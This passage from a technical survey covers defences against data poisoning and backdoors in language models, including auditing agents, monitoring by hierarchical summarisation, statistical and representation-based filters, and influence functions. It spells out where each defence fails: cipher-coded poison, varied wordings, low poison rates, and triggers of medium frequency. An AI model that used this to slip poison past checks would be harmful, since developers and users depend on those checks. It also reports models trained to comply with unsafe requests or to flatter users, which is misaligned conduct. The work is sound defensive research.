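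Averaging verdicts on single examples doesn't test the dataset as a whole. LatticeFlow's *Data Poisoning*, the documentation of a commercial screening tool, describes a scorer that gives each example 1 if it is clean, 0.5 if it contains a possible trigger with a harmless completion, and 0 if it contains both a trigger and a harmful completion. The tool reports the average, and a score of 1.0 is documented as meaning "dataset is clean and safe to use for training". A pointwise undetectable set would score 1.0. A million examples that included 250 blatant backdoors would average 0.99975, which also rounds to 1.0.

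### An agent that audits the whole job

A fine-tuning provider has an advantage over someone who collects web pages, because one customer supplies the entire dataset and the provider can examine the resulting model before anyone uses it. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an auditing agent to use this advantage. The agent is a language model with tools and instructions to investigate a fine-tuning job and rate its risk from 0 to 10.

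The agent can view single examples from the dataset or request a summary of the whole dataset. It can ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question. It can also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either in its standard form or adapted to whatever the agent suspects. Finally, it can write Python code, for example to decode a cipher.

The team tested the agent on 13 models that they had fine-tuned from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight were fine-tuned on datasets from attacks in the research literature, including coded text, a backdoor, number sequences from a misaligned model, and a set in which only 10 of 1,000 examples were poisoned. The other five were fine-tuned on benign datasets: two collections of general assistant data (Alpaca and HelpSteer), questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent, which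 ran on Claude Sonnet 4, audited each model 20 times with each combination of tools, for a total of over 1,400 audits.

Ordinary moderation was of little use on these datasets. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged nothing in most of the attack sets. It flagged examples in two sets that the team made partly from HelpSteer, but it also flags 10.75% of HelpSteer itself. In the set with 10 poisoned examples, all the flagged examples were clean, including a passage musing about death.

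The agent did better. The table shows the share of attack audits it flagged at each allowed false positive rate.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| View data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Query models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| View data, query models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| View data, query models, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
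| View data, query models, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| View data, query models, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| View data, query models, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of the above with the adapted benchmark, plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the agent detected 23.1% of the attacks when it could only view the data and 56.2% when it had all the tools. Querying the models was nearly useless on its own because several of them behaved normally unless the question contained a trigger or was written in the right code. The agent could work out what to try by reading the data. In one audit, it learned a cipher from three training examples, asked both models a harmful question in that cipher, and got a harmful answer only from the fine-tuned one. Neither the standard benchmark nor any single training example had revealed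 this behavior.

The agent therefore judges the dataset as a whole by forming a theory from a few examples and testing it on the model, rather than by computing a statistic over the examples. This works well when the poison follows a rule that a reader can work out. It worked worst on the number sequences, which had no such rule. When the agent did flag that set, it was often because it mistook the prompts' strict instructions to return only numbers for an attempt to get around safeguards. The backdoored set, by contrast, got some of the highest risk scores. Egler and colleagues suggest that Claude's training data probably included descriptions of this kind of backdoor, so the result may overstate how well the agent would do on a new kind of attack.

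### Why more tools did not always help

Some differences in the table are hard to believe. Adding the summary to the adapted benchmark reduced detection from 47.7% to 4.2% at a 1% false positive rate, and then adding Python raised it to 56.2%. Python was useful for ciphers, but the agent also used it to pick random line numbers and write its reasoning as comments.

The threshold probably explains most of this. Extra tools made the agent rate the attacks as riskier, but they also raised the scores of some benign models. Each combination of tools had only 100 benign audits, so a 1% false positive rate allows one false alarm. The risk scores appear to be whole numbers, so if two or three benign audits score 9, the threshold has to rise to 10 and every attack rated 9 is missed. At a 5% false positive rate, where a few odd audits matter less, all four combinations that included the data, both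 models and a benchmark detected about 58% to 60% of the attacks.

The 56.2% is therefore less certain than it looks. Even if the audits had been independent, one false alarm in 100 would be compatible with an actual false positive rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. They weren't independent, because they covered only five benign datasets. A provider would want to know the rate on thousands of ordinary customers, especially since most flags would be wrong if attacks were rare.

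An agent can fixate on whatever it reads first, and averaging over repeated audits helps with this source of error. In another experiment, the team ran ten audits of the same model and gave the reports to a further agent, which could investigate further before giving a final score. With access to the data and the models, this method detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. A single audit with these tools cost about $1 and an average fine-tuning job cost $120, so ten audits would be affordable.

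Repeating the audit can't correct an error that every audit shares, and some benign datasets scored high for reasons that any careful auditor might find. The model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very coherently. The teaching examples of insecure code could help someone write an exploit. Fine-tuning on Alpaca can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. The agent objected to what it considered false medical information in the protein questions.

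These are false positives because the team labelled each dataset by whether it came from an attack, while the agent was instructed to judge how dangerous the fine-tuned model was. A provider might want to know that a customer's harmless dataset had damaged the model's safeguards, but would be wrong to accuse the customer of an attack. Egler and colleagues also point out that a strong enough auditor can get a benign model to misbehave, so better tools could make the agent suspect every model.

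### Summarising a dataset

The agent needs a summary tool because it reads very little of the data. A typical audit with access to the data and the models lasted about 24 turns, and each request to view the data returned one example. If the agent looked at 20 random examples from the set in which 10 of 1,000 were poisoned, it would have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example.

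Recursive summarisation avoids this problem by having other models read everything. The tool divides the dataset into chunks of 100 examples and gives each chunk to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, with instructions to copy out any suspicious lines in full. A second instance summarises the reports, and the auditing agent receives both the summary and the reports. With this tool, the agent detected the set with 10 poisoned examples, which it mostly missed without the tool.

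Anthropic has used a similar method to monitor customers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system that summarises each interaction with a model that can operate a computer, then summarises the summaries, usually for one user at a time. The paper gives the example of a request to click a button on a website, which could be part of a routine software test or one of thousands of clicks that defraud an advertiser. A classifier that only gives each request a score can't distinguish the two, but a report on everything the user did might help tell them apart.

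An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and its summary to a few hundred, so hundreds of summaries fit into one prompt. Anthropic staff compared summaries with the originals and judged 96% of them accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful. Sumers and colleagues say the reports on users are harder to evaluate because they involve more inference.

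These numbers are encouraging for monitoring, but a summary counted as complete if it kept what a reader would consider important. In a coordinated set of poisoned examples, the evidence may be a detail that looks trivial in each one, such as a choice of brand or an unusual phrase. A summary is likely to omit such a detail unless the summariser is already treating it as potentially important.

Splitting the dataset into chunks loses further information. In the earlier corpus, a poisoner has put the same phrase in 250 of a million documents. If the tool splits the corpus at random into 10,000 chunks of 100, about 244 chunks will contain the phrase once and three will contain it twice. No summariser would report a repetition, so the final summary could not show how often the phrase appears. Grouping the examples by user, as Anthropic does, avoids this only when the whole pattern comes from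 one account.

### Looking for themes before judging examples

A judge can also read the whole dataset first and single examples afterwards. *Insider Training*, by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, tested such a judge against a simulated insider at an AI company. The insider wanted training that was meant to shorten a model's answers to also make it favour either turkeys or the United Kingdom. The judge, GPT-5-mini, first examined all the examples together for suspicious themes, then went through them one by one and flagged those that fitted a theme.

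When a quarter of the prompts were poisoned, the judge caught 19% of the poison about turkeys with no false positives, but only 7% of the poison about the United Kingdom, with 3% false positives. A filter that compared the meaning of each example with a clean dataset caught 68% of the turkey poison and 6% of the United Kingdom poison. The difference is probably because poison is easier to hide in a common subject, and the United Kingdom appears in 2.2% of the ordinary prompts while turkeys appear in 0.1%.

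The team also poisoned two entire datasets of 10,000 examples each, after filtering out open references to the target. The judge flagged 4% of the examples in one and 10% in the other. As a control, the team deleted 10% of the examples at random, which removed at least as many poisoned examples as the judge had flagged.

Using a clean dataset for comparison also led to false positives. Draganov and colleagues applied their filters to a clean set of harmful requests of the kind that developers use to teach models to refuse. They had tuned a filter based on word frequencies to a false positive rate of 10% on ordinary prompts, but it flagged 77.6% of the examples in this set. The filter based on meaning flagged 13.6% at the same setting. The filters flagged these examples because they differ from ordinary prompts, even though they weren't poisoned. This is again the problem of the unknown clean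 distribution, and a developer who trains on many kinds of data would run into it constantly.

### Describing data through a model's internals

Counting is more reliable than summarising if the developer knows what to count. Recent work finds candidates to count using a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs.

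Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 61,500 labelled features were active anywhere in it. They could then look for features that occurred together more often than chance predicts. If p(i) is the share of texts with feature i, and p(i, j) the share with both i and j, their measure is

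log[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / (−log p(i, j)).

This value is 0 when the features are independent and 1 when neither occurs without the other. The team searched for pairs with high values but unrelated labels, because a link between related labels, such as "dog" and "pet", is unsurprising.

In a test with known answers, the team mixed 10 artificial texts with odd combinations of features, such as Croatian with many emojis, into a corpus of 990 ordinary ones. The feature counts recovered the planted combinations. A language model that was given the whole dataset in its prompt and listed unexpected correlations found them only sometimes, and its answers changed when the team shuffled the texts.

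The measure works best when the features are rare elsewhere. If two features occur in the same 10 of 1,000 texts and nowhere else, it equals 1. If each also occurs separately in 40 other texts, it falls to about 0.3, even though the planted combination is equally common. With about 1.9 billion possible pairs of features, some will occur together by chance, so a person has to review the top results to decide which matter.

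Jiang and colleagues also examined 10,000 examples from the fine-tuning data for Tulu-3, an open model. Mathematics prompts with lists or formulas tended to go with responses that contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, while another model fine-tuned from the same base never did. Multi-part problems with a named character triggered it most, sometimes even when the problem was about programming. The phrase came from a formatting instruction that Tulu-3's developers had given to the model that wrote the examples. This coordination through a shared template was benign, but it worked much like a backdoor.

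The method can only detect what the autoencoder has learned to represent. Goodfire, which supplied the autoencoder, had removed many features related to harmful content, making it less useful for finding poisoned data.

A similar approach can predict what a model will learn from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, grouped pairs whose answers contained similar concepts. For each group and each cluster of related features, they calculated

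Δ = (average of u inside the group) − (average of u outside it),

where u measures how much more the features appear in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. Subtracting the outside average removes tendencies that run through the whole dataset, such as chosen answers being longer. The team ran a two-sample test on each difference and kept only effects that had the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

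To check the predictions, they trained an 8B model on Dolci, an open preference dataset, and measured how its answers changed. The predicted changes explained about 90% of the variation in the actual ones. A second version, which grouped examples by prompt type, explained 58%, perhaps because many of its groups contained only about 0.1% of the data.

The tests showed that parts of Dolci rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and standard safety benchmarks confirmed that training on Dolci made the model comply more often. Other groups of examples taught the model to flatter people who proposed speculative physics, or to add web links when discussing sensitive subjects, and nearly all of the links were invented. Nothing suggests that anyone planted these patterns, so a significant result is weak evidence of an attack.

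It is unknown how often the tests would find deliberate poison. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in 5% of the data, including a habit of mentioning goblins, but they did this to compare ways of suppressing traits they already knew about. Removing the examples behind a pattern that the tests had found did not always prevent the behaviour. When the team filtered out a group of examples that taught the model to write questionable fan fiction, training still strengthened the behaviour somewhat. They later found a substantially larger group of similar examples in the data from an earlier stage of training.

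## Experiments on repeated text, from duplicates to word and label correlations

Examples that serve one goal often share text, which may be a whole document, a sentence, or one word that always comes with the same answer. A program can count these repetitions without judging the content. Developers already run some of these searches routinely for other reasons. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that models trained on text without duplicates copy their training data about ten times less often and need fewer training steps.

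### Four ways to find copies

The simplest way to find duplicates is exact hashing. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short number. Identical documents always get the same number, so a program can find exact copies by sorting the numbers. This would find one article posted unchanged on 250 websites, but not two copies that differ by a comma.

Lee and colleagues considered exact matching insufficient for web text, because many pages come from one template and differ only in a name, a date or a price. To find these, they used MinHash, which represents each document by its n-grams (runs of n consecutive words, here five). The similarity of two documents is their Jaccard index,

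J = (n-grams found in both) / (n-grams found in either).

Computing J for every pair of documents in a large corpus would take too long. MinHash instead applies a random hash function to every n-gram in a document and keeps the smallest value. The smallest value across two documents is equally likely to come from any of their n-grams, so their minimums match with probability J. MinHash repeats this with thousands of hash functions, and the resulting list of minimums is the document's signature.

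Locality-sensitive hashing then finds similar signatures without comparing them all. The program cuts each signature into r pieces of b values and compares two documents only if they agree on at least one whole piece, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − Jᵇ)ʳ.

Lee and colleagues used 450 pieces of 20 values. With these settings, a pair with a J of 0.8 has a 99.5% chance of being compared, a pair at 0.7 has about a 30% chance, and a pair at 0.5 has a 0.04% chance. The program then uses slower, more exact measures to check the pairs it has selected.

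MinHash would expose 250 long posts made from one template, but not a slogan inside 250 otherwise unrelated articles. Two 500-word documents that share only one ten-word sentence have six 5-grams in common out of 986, so J is 0.006. Short documents are also a problem, since two 100-word comments that differ in three scattered words have a J of only 0.73. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) points out that MinHash also produces false matches because it ignores the order of the n-grams, which makes long documents more likely to look alike by accident.

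Repeated-substring search is better suited to finding the slogan. The program joins the whole corpus into one sequence and alphabetically sorts every suffix, meaning the text from each position to the end. For "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Sorting puts suffixes that begin with the same passage next to each other, such as "ana" and "anana", so one pass through the list finds every repetition. Lee and colleagues built the list for C4, a 350-gigabyte collection of web pages, in less than 12 hours on one large machine.

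They counted a match only if it was at least 50 tokens long. Matches of fewer than 10 tokens were very common. When they checked matches by hand, they found no false positives at 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe. This caution is sensible when deleting text, but it misses a repeated slogan of a dozen words. In a collection of single sentences from the news, 90% of the examples were shorter than 50 tokens and could not have matched anything. Many comments and product reviews would also be too short.

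None of these methods would match the same argument in different words, but embedding-based deduplication might. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. In *ManufactuBERT*, Armingaud and Besançon (2025) applied one such method, SemDeDup, to web pages about manufacturing. They computed an embedding for each page, grouped the pages into 1,000 clusters, and deleted pages that were too close to another in the same cluster. Together with MinHash, this removed about 80% of the original 21 million pages.

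Most of those pages were presumably innocent copies or honest pages on the same subject, and an embedding can't distinguish these from a campaign's pages. It may also miss a planted sentence in a long page. Armingaud and Besançon split long pages into chunks of 512 tokens and averaged the embeddings, so one sentence would have little effect on the average.

### Deleting copies without asking why they exist

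Deduplication usually deletes the extra copies. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the process for a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The pipeline uses exact hashing, then MinHash, then a token-by-token comparison of the remaining pairs. When two documents match, it deletes the one from the lower-priority source or the one of lower quality. *SoftDedup* (2024) instead gives duplicates less weight in training. Neither approach investigates why the copies exist. Lee and colleagues also say that they did not focus on the nature of the text they removed.

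Deduplication still offers some protection. If a poisoner posts the same document 250 times, deduplication leaves one copy, and in the experiments by Souly and colleagues even 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work. But deduplication also destroys evidence, as it did for the repeated instructions in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. A developer could keep that evidence with little effort by recording the size of each group of copies, along with the sites and dates, before deleting anything.

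The record would consist mostly of benign coordination. Lee and colleagues found that many near-duplicates were computer-generated pages or one news story carried by several sites. They also found that a 61-word sentence about wedding design appeared 61,036 times in C4. The number of copies alone is therefore weak evidence of poisoning. A developer would have to look for more unusual patterns, such as unrelated sites publishing the same product review within an hour.

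Reflection AI also searches its corpus for the questions in its evaluation tests. It calculates the share of a question's 13-grams that appear in a document and removes the document if the share is 30% or more. Unlike the Jaccard index, this measure does not depend on the length of the surrounding text, so it can find a short text inside a long one. A developer who had found one poisoned document could search for related ones in the same way, but the method needs a known text to start from.

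### Counting phrases

A defender who doesn't know which text to search for can count every phrase and compare the counts with those in a reference corpus. Sorting the dataset's suffixes makes this practical because it puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) used an index of sorted suffixes to look up phrases in RedPajama, a large open corpus.

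Suppose again that a phrase appears 250 times when we expect it once. If appearances are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of 250 or more is about 1 in 10⁴⁹³.

Now suppose the same message comes in 50 different wordings, each of which should also appear once but instead appears about five times. The probability of a given wording appearing five or more times by chance is about 0.0037, which would be fairly good evidence if the defender had picked that wording in advance. But among a billion phrases that should each appear once, about 3.7 million will appear at least five times by chance, and the 50 poisoned ones will be among them. In a search of that size, a phrase needs about 13 appearances to stand out.

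Varying the wording spread the evidence across 50 wordings but did not remove it. If the defender knew that they belonged together, they would count 250 appearances where 50 were expected, an excess of 28 standard deviations. Embeddings could perhaps group the wordings, but they would also group text from people who independently hold the same opinion. The defender would therefore need an expected count for each opinion, and opinions change faster than phrases do.

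The Poisson calculation also underestimates how often a phrase's count will jump in honest text, because phrases come in bursts. After an election or a product launch, thousands of people use a phrase that was rare the month before. Text written by language models can also make some words unusually common without any poisoning. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared word frequencies in the output of Llama with and without instruction tuning, and found words that the tuned version used far more often. The probable cause is training on people's ratings. If a suspect corpus contains more machine-written text than the reference does, these words will look planted.

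*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter based on word-frequency ratios on fine-tuning data. The filter caught every example with a fixed trigger word, but only 4% to 5% of poisoned examples without telltale words, close to its 3.6% false positive rate on clean data.

### Words that predict a label

Counts become more informative when each example has a label. Much of the early research on poisoned text was about classifiers, which might, for example, label a film review positive or negative. An attacker who wants the trigger to produce a particular label has to plant examples that pair the two, so a defender can look for words that predict a label too well.

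He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, measured this with a z-score. If n examples contain a word, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p is the share of all examples with that label, then

z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p) / n).

With two equally common labels, p is 0.5. A word that appears only in 100 poisoned examples, all with the same label, has a p̂ of 1 and a z-score of 10. If the word also has 2,000 ordinary uses, split evenly between the labels, p̂ falls to 1,100/2,100, or about 0.524, and the z-score falls to about 2.2. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, roughly 700 would score that high for a given label by chance. In general, k poisoned examples and m evenly split ordinary uses give a z-score of k/√(k + m), so ordinary uses dilute the signal as clean documents dilute a pool.

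The formula treats any departure from an even split as suspicious, but many words predict a label even in unpoisoned data. "Excellent", for example, is naturally more common in positive reviews. He et al. dealt with this by flagging only words whose scores were about 18 standard deviations or more from the average for all words. They then deleted every example that had both a flagged word and its associated label.

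They tested the filter on four datasets of about 12,000 to 108,000 examples, covering film reviews (SST-2), offensive posts (OLID), news topics (AG News), and whether a passage answers a question (QNLI). They poisoned 20% of each dataset with one of three kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, or an unusual sentence structure. The table gives the share of poisoned examples the filter caught and, in brackets, the share of clean examples it flagged.

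| Dataset | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% (0.0%) | 100% (24.6%) | 98.8% (26.5%) |
| OLID | 100% (0.0%) | 100% (3.9%) | 98.8% (1.1%) |
| AG News | 100% (3.6%) | 100% (5.5%) | 74.1% (12.1%) |
| QNLI | 100% (0.0%) | 100% (0.3%) | 99.5% (2.9%) |

The results for sentence structure are surprising because that trigger isn't a word. Sentences with the same structure probably share function words such as "when" and "if", which become associated with the label. This would also explain some of the false positives, because honest writers use these words too.

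For AG News, He and colleagues added a filter that applies the same z-score to grammatical structures. Together, the two filters caught 92.8% of the poison but also flagged 32.1% of the clean examples. The backdoor in the resulting model still worked 99.5% of the time, because the filters had missed about 1,550 poisoned examples. These made up roughly 2% of the remaining data, which was enough to implant the backdoor. A filter with a high true positive rate can therefore fail to stop an attack if the attacker planted far more poison than the backdoor needed.

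A poison rate of 20% also makes detection easier. In SST-2, that is about 13,500 examples, enough to correlate even a common word strongly with a label. The filter worked about equally well for rare, medium and common trigger words. When the team lowered the rate to 1% and used the sentence-structure trigger, the word filter missed 17.1% of the poison in SST-2 and 0.4% in QNLI, while flagging about a fifth of the clean examples in each. It still did much better than two methods that rely on a model's internal representations, which missed 72% and 99% of the poison in QNLI at that rate.

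When the team counted pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words, the filter failed completely against rare-word triggers, and the backdoor worked 100% of the time. The triggers were at random positions, so their neighbours were presumably different each time and no pair became common. This is the same problem as with the 50 wordings, except that here the defender caused it by counting pairs.

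### Which trigger words are hardest to find

Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021) had earlier concluded in *BFClass* that words of medium frequency are the hardest triggers to defend against. A rare trigger stands out because nearly all the examples that contain it have the same label, and many classifiers replace rare words with an "unknown" marker. A very common trigger is harder to spot because it also appears in many clean examples, but the attacker has to outweigh those examples. The share of the dataset that had to be poisoned rose almost in proportion to the word's frequency.

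For the classifier BERT, Li and colleagues estimated that a backdoor that works at least 90% of the time needs a poisoned share, in percent, of at least

0.15 + 0.092 × (percentage of examples that contain the word).

For a word in 5% of examples, this is 0.61%, or about 260 of the 42,500 film reviews in one of their datasets. Their method, BFClass, first screens examples one at a time, using a language model trained to recognise words that don't belong in a text to pick the most suspicious word in each. It then counts how often each word was picked in examples with the same label, and treats a word as a trigger only if its count exceeds the minimum that a working backdoor would need.

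In the film reviews, the model picked each of the five planted words 334 to 395 times under one label, above their minimums of 176 to 282. It picked "the" 713 times, more than any planted word, but the minimum for a word that common was 3,679. The innocent word closest to its minimum was picked 4 times, against a minimum of 65.

For each flagged word, BFClass deletes the examples in which that word was the most suspicious. For every other example containing the word, it tests whether removing the word changes the poisoned classifier's answer, and deletes the example if it does.

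Li and colleagues tested BFClass on three sets of reviews with 8,000 to 42,500 examples each, where 5% of the examples were poisoned with medium-frequency trigger words. BFClass found every trigger and flagged no other words. It deleted 95% to 97% of the poisoned examples and, judging by its precision, less than 0.3% of the clean ones. The triggers produced the attacker's label 91% to 95% of the time before the deletion and 11% to 16% of the time afterwards, about the same as in a classifier trained without any poison.

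The team also tried leaving out parts of the method. When they used only label counts across the dataset, fewer than 2% of the flagged words were real triggers. When they used only per-example screening for suspicious words, fewer than 5% were. Combining the two made no mistakes, probably because they make different errors. Counting wrongly flags words like "excellent", which predict a label but fit their sentences, while screening wrongly flags odd words in honest reviews, which don't recur.

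This near-perfect result depends on knowing a lot about the attack. BFClass looks only for single words, and the minimum comes from experiments with known triggers on the same kind of classifier. BFClass would also miss an attacker who accepted a backdoor that worked half the time.

### When there is no label

A chatbot writes free text, so there is no label to correlate with. *ConfGuard* (2025) cites the large range of possible outputs as a reason defences built for classifiers don't transfer directly. A defender could treat every word of the response as a label and test it against every word of the prompt, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words on each side gives 2.5 billion pairs. The planted behaviour may also be something no single word expresses, such as a favourable tone. Correlating concepts instead, as Jiang and colleagues did with a sparse autoencoder, helps with tone but still leaves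 many pairs.

A defender who already suspects something specific needs fewer tests. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) screened datasets of stories and code by measuring how much more probable each text became when a language model first received a prompt expressing the suspected bias. Statistics over the whole dataset flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. They detected evidence that keyword filters and language-model judges had missed when screening single examples from the biased datasets. However, the defender has to name the bias first, and zero false alarms in 12 trials is compatible with a false positive rate as high as about 26%.

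*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) counts phrases in the model's answers instead of in its training data, and doesn't require knowing the poison in advance. The method is for poison tied to a task, such as poison that makes a model mention a certain place whenever it writes a short poem. It needs access to the model before and after fine-tuning, but not to the training data.

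The method first gives the original and fine-tuned models prompts from 141 tasks and measures how far their next-word predictions differ. It keeps the three tasks with the largest differences. For each, it collects answers from both models and looks for phrases of one to six words that appear in at least three of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's. At least one significant word in the phrase must also be absent from the prompt, so that merely repeating the question doesn't raise an alarm. The method reports poisoning if a single phrase appears in at least 60% of the answers to a task.

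The team tested this on 216 poisoned models from two families, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. Detection was effective across a range of settings and improved with the strength of the attack, with few false positives on clean models. Counting answers helps because a phrase in 10 of 1,010 training examples is easy to overlook, but if the poison works, the same phrase turns up in most of the model's answers on that task.

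Varied wording can spread the signal out again. Some of the poisoned models were meant to mention any member of a category, such as any animal. If a model named ten animals equally often, one per answer, no name would appear in more than 10% of the answers, far below the threshold. A weak attack that affects 30% of answers would also go undetected.

The test could flag a harmless recurring phrase, such as Tulu-3's "I hope it is correct". It would probably miss a backdoor, because the prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger.

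## Experiments using a trained model's representations and influence functions

Counting phrases fails when poisoned examples share a purpose but few words. A model trained on those examples may still represent them similarly, so a developer can record the model's internal activity on each example and look for a group whose activity differs from the rest. The developer can also use influence functions to estimate how much each example contributed to a particular behaviour. Each example gets its own score, but that score depends on the rest of the dataset because the model was trained on all of it.

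### A shared direction

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A model with a backdoor has learned to respond strongly to the trigger. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that this makes the representations of poisoned examples more similar to one another than to those of clean examples with the same label. In the simplest case, the trigger moves all the poisoned representations in the same direction.

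Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, looks for the group that poisoned examples form. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, by Gao, Peng and colleagues, describes the procedure. For each label, the method divides the examples into two clusters by their activity in a hidden layer, then uses a measure such as the silhouette score to decide whether the split is real. This score compares each example's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the other one.

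The spectral signature method looks for the direction instead. For each label, the developer subtracts the average representation from every example and finds the direction in which the examples vary most. An example's score is how far it lies along that direction, and the developer removes the highest scores and retrains. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned, and the poison shifts them by μ standard deviations in one direction, the variance in that direction rises by

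ε(1 − ε)μ².

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that this method often removed all of the poisoned examples. After retraining, the network's error rate on inputs with the trigger was within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data. They argue that a network with many spare parameters tends to amplify the trigger in its representations because the trigger is such a useful clue to the label. This would make the poisoned examples easier to detect.

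### What the covariance shows

Suppose a dataset has 5,000 examples, each with 500 dimensions, and clean examples have a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. If poison shifts 5% of the examples by 3 standard deviations in one direction, the variance in that direction rises by 0.05 × 0.95 × 9, or about 0.43.

The developer doesn't know the direction and has to search all of them, so some directions will look unusual by chance. According to random-matrix theory, with n examples and d dimensions, an added variance below √(d/n) is hidden by this noise. The threshold here is √(500/5,000), or about 0.32, so the poison is detectable, though not by much. The largest variance in any direction would be about 1.73 in a clean dataset of this size and about 1.76 in the poisoned one.

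The same poison is very hard to detect in single examples. The squared length of a clean representation averages 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. The poison adds 9, or about 0.3 standard deviations. A length-based screen that flags 1% of clean examples would catch about 2% of the poisoned ones.

Projecting every example onto the direction of greatest variance works much better, even though noise reduces the estimated direction's correlation with the true one to about 0.6. The poisoned examples therefore lie about 1.8 standard deviations from the clean mean instead of 3. A cutoff that flags 1% of clean examples then catches about 31% of the poisoned ones, compared with 75% if the developer knew the true direction.

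As poison gets rarer, it soon falls below the detection threshold. At 1%, a shift of 3 adds a variance of only 0.09, and the shift would have to be about 5.7 to be detectable. Yet in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), attacks on code models succeeded 100% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned. The two representation-based methods that He and colleagues tested missed most of the poison at that rate, perhaps because it fell below the threshold.

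This problem gets worse as datasets grow if the number of poisoned examples stays nearly constant. With 250 poisoned examples and a shift of 3 standard deviations, the poison falls below the threshold once the dataset has more than about 9,600 examples. In a corpus of 155 million documents, the shift would have to be about 33 standard deviations to reach the threshold. A shift that large would make each poisoned example detectable from the length of its representation, so the developer wouldn't need to look for a shared direction. Pooling through the covariance is therefore most useful for datasets of moderate size, or for one label or source at a time.

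Clustering can fail even when the covariance reveals the poison. The usual method, 2-means, chooses the split that most reduces the variance within the two clusters. Separating the poison in this example would reduce that variance by 0.43, but cutting any bell-shaped distribution in half reduces it by about 0.64, so 2-means would instead split the clean examples into two equal groups. Activation clustering would detect the poison only if it were more common or further from the other examples.

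### When clean data has directions of its own

Real representations vary more in some directions than in others. If clean reviews differ greatly in length or formality, the direction of greatest variance may reflect style, in which case honest reviews written in unusual styles will score highest. This problem, too, arises because the clean distribution is unknown.

SPECTRE, which Jonathan Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, is designed to remove this ordinary variation first. It estimates the covariance of the clean examples and rescales the data so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. A direction in which clean reviews had a variance of 5 would then have a variance of 1, and the 1.43 produced by the poison would stand out. The estimate has to be robust, so that a minority of odd examples has little effect on it. An ordinary covariance estimate would include the poison,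 and rescaling by it would reduce the variance in the poisoned direction to 1 as well.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found that SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean examples in some image datasets but not in others.

Gao and colleagues note that developers using spectral signatures or SPECTRE must know the poisoned share in advance to decide how many examples to remove. All three methods work best on backdoors that respond to the trigger in any input, and they are ineffective when the backdoor also requires the input to belong to a particular class. All three examine one label at a time, so, like the label counts, they don't transfer easily to a chatbot.

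Telltale, a method by Gao and colleagues, instead records the model's loss (its error) on every example throughout training. It converts each record into frequencies, as one might do with a sound, and clusters the examples to find any whose patterns differ from the rest. The clustering algorithm can return a single group, so it doesn't have to split a clean dataset in two. In tests on images, audio and text, Telltale caught at least 95.5% of the poisoned examples, with a false positive rate of at most 0.61%. This is impressive for a method that doesn't need clean data or knowledge of what share of the data is poisoned. But at that maximum rate, only about 4% of the examples it flagged would be poisoned in a dataset with 250 poisoned examples in a million.

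### How influence functions work

A shared direction shows that some examples are alike inside the model, but not that they caused any harm. An influence function estimates a training example's causal effect, meaning how the model's behaviour would change if that example had more or less weight.

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect would be to remove it and train the model again, but doing this for every example would take too much compute. Influence functions instead estimate the result from the trained model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to minimise the total loss. An example's gradient describes how its loss changes as each parameter changes, and at the minimum the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. If one example is removed, retraining moves the parameters until the remaining gradients sum to zero again. How far they move depends on how sharply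 the total loss curves in each direction, which is recorded in a matrix called the Hessian, H.

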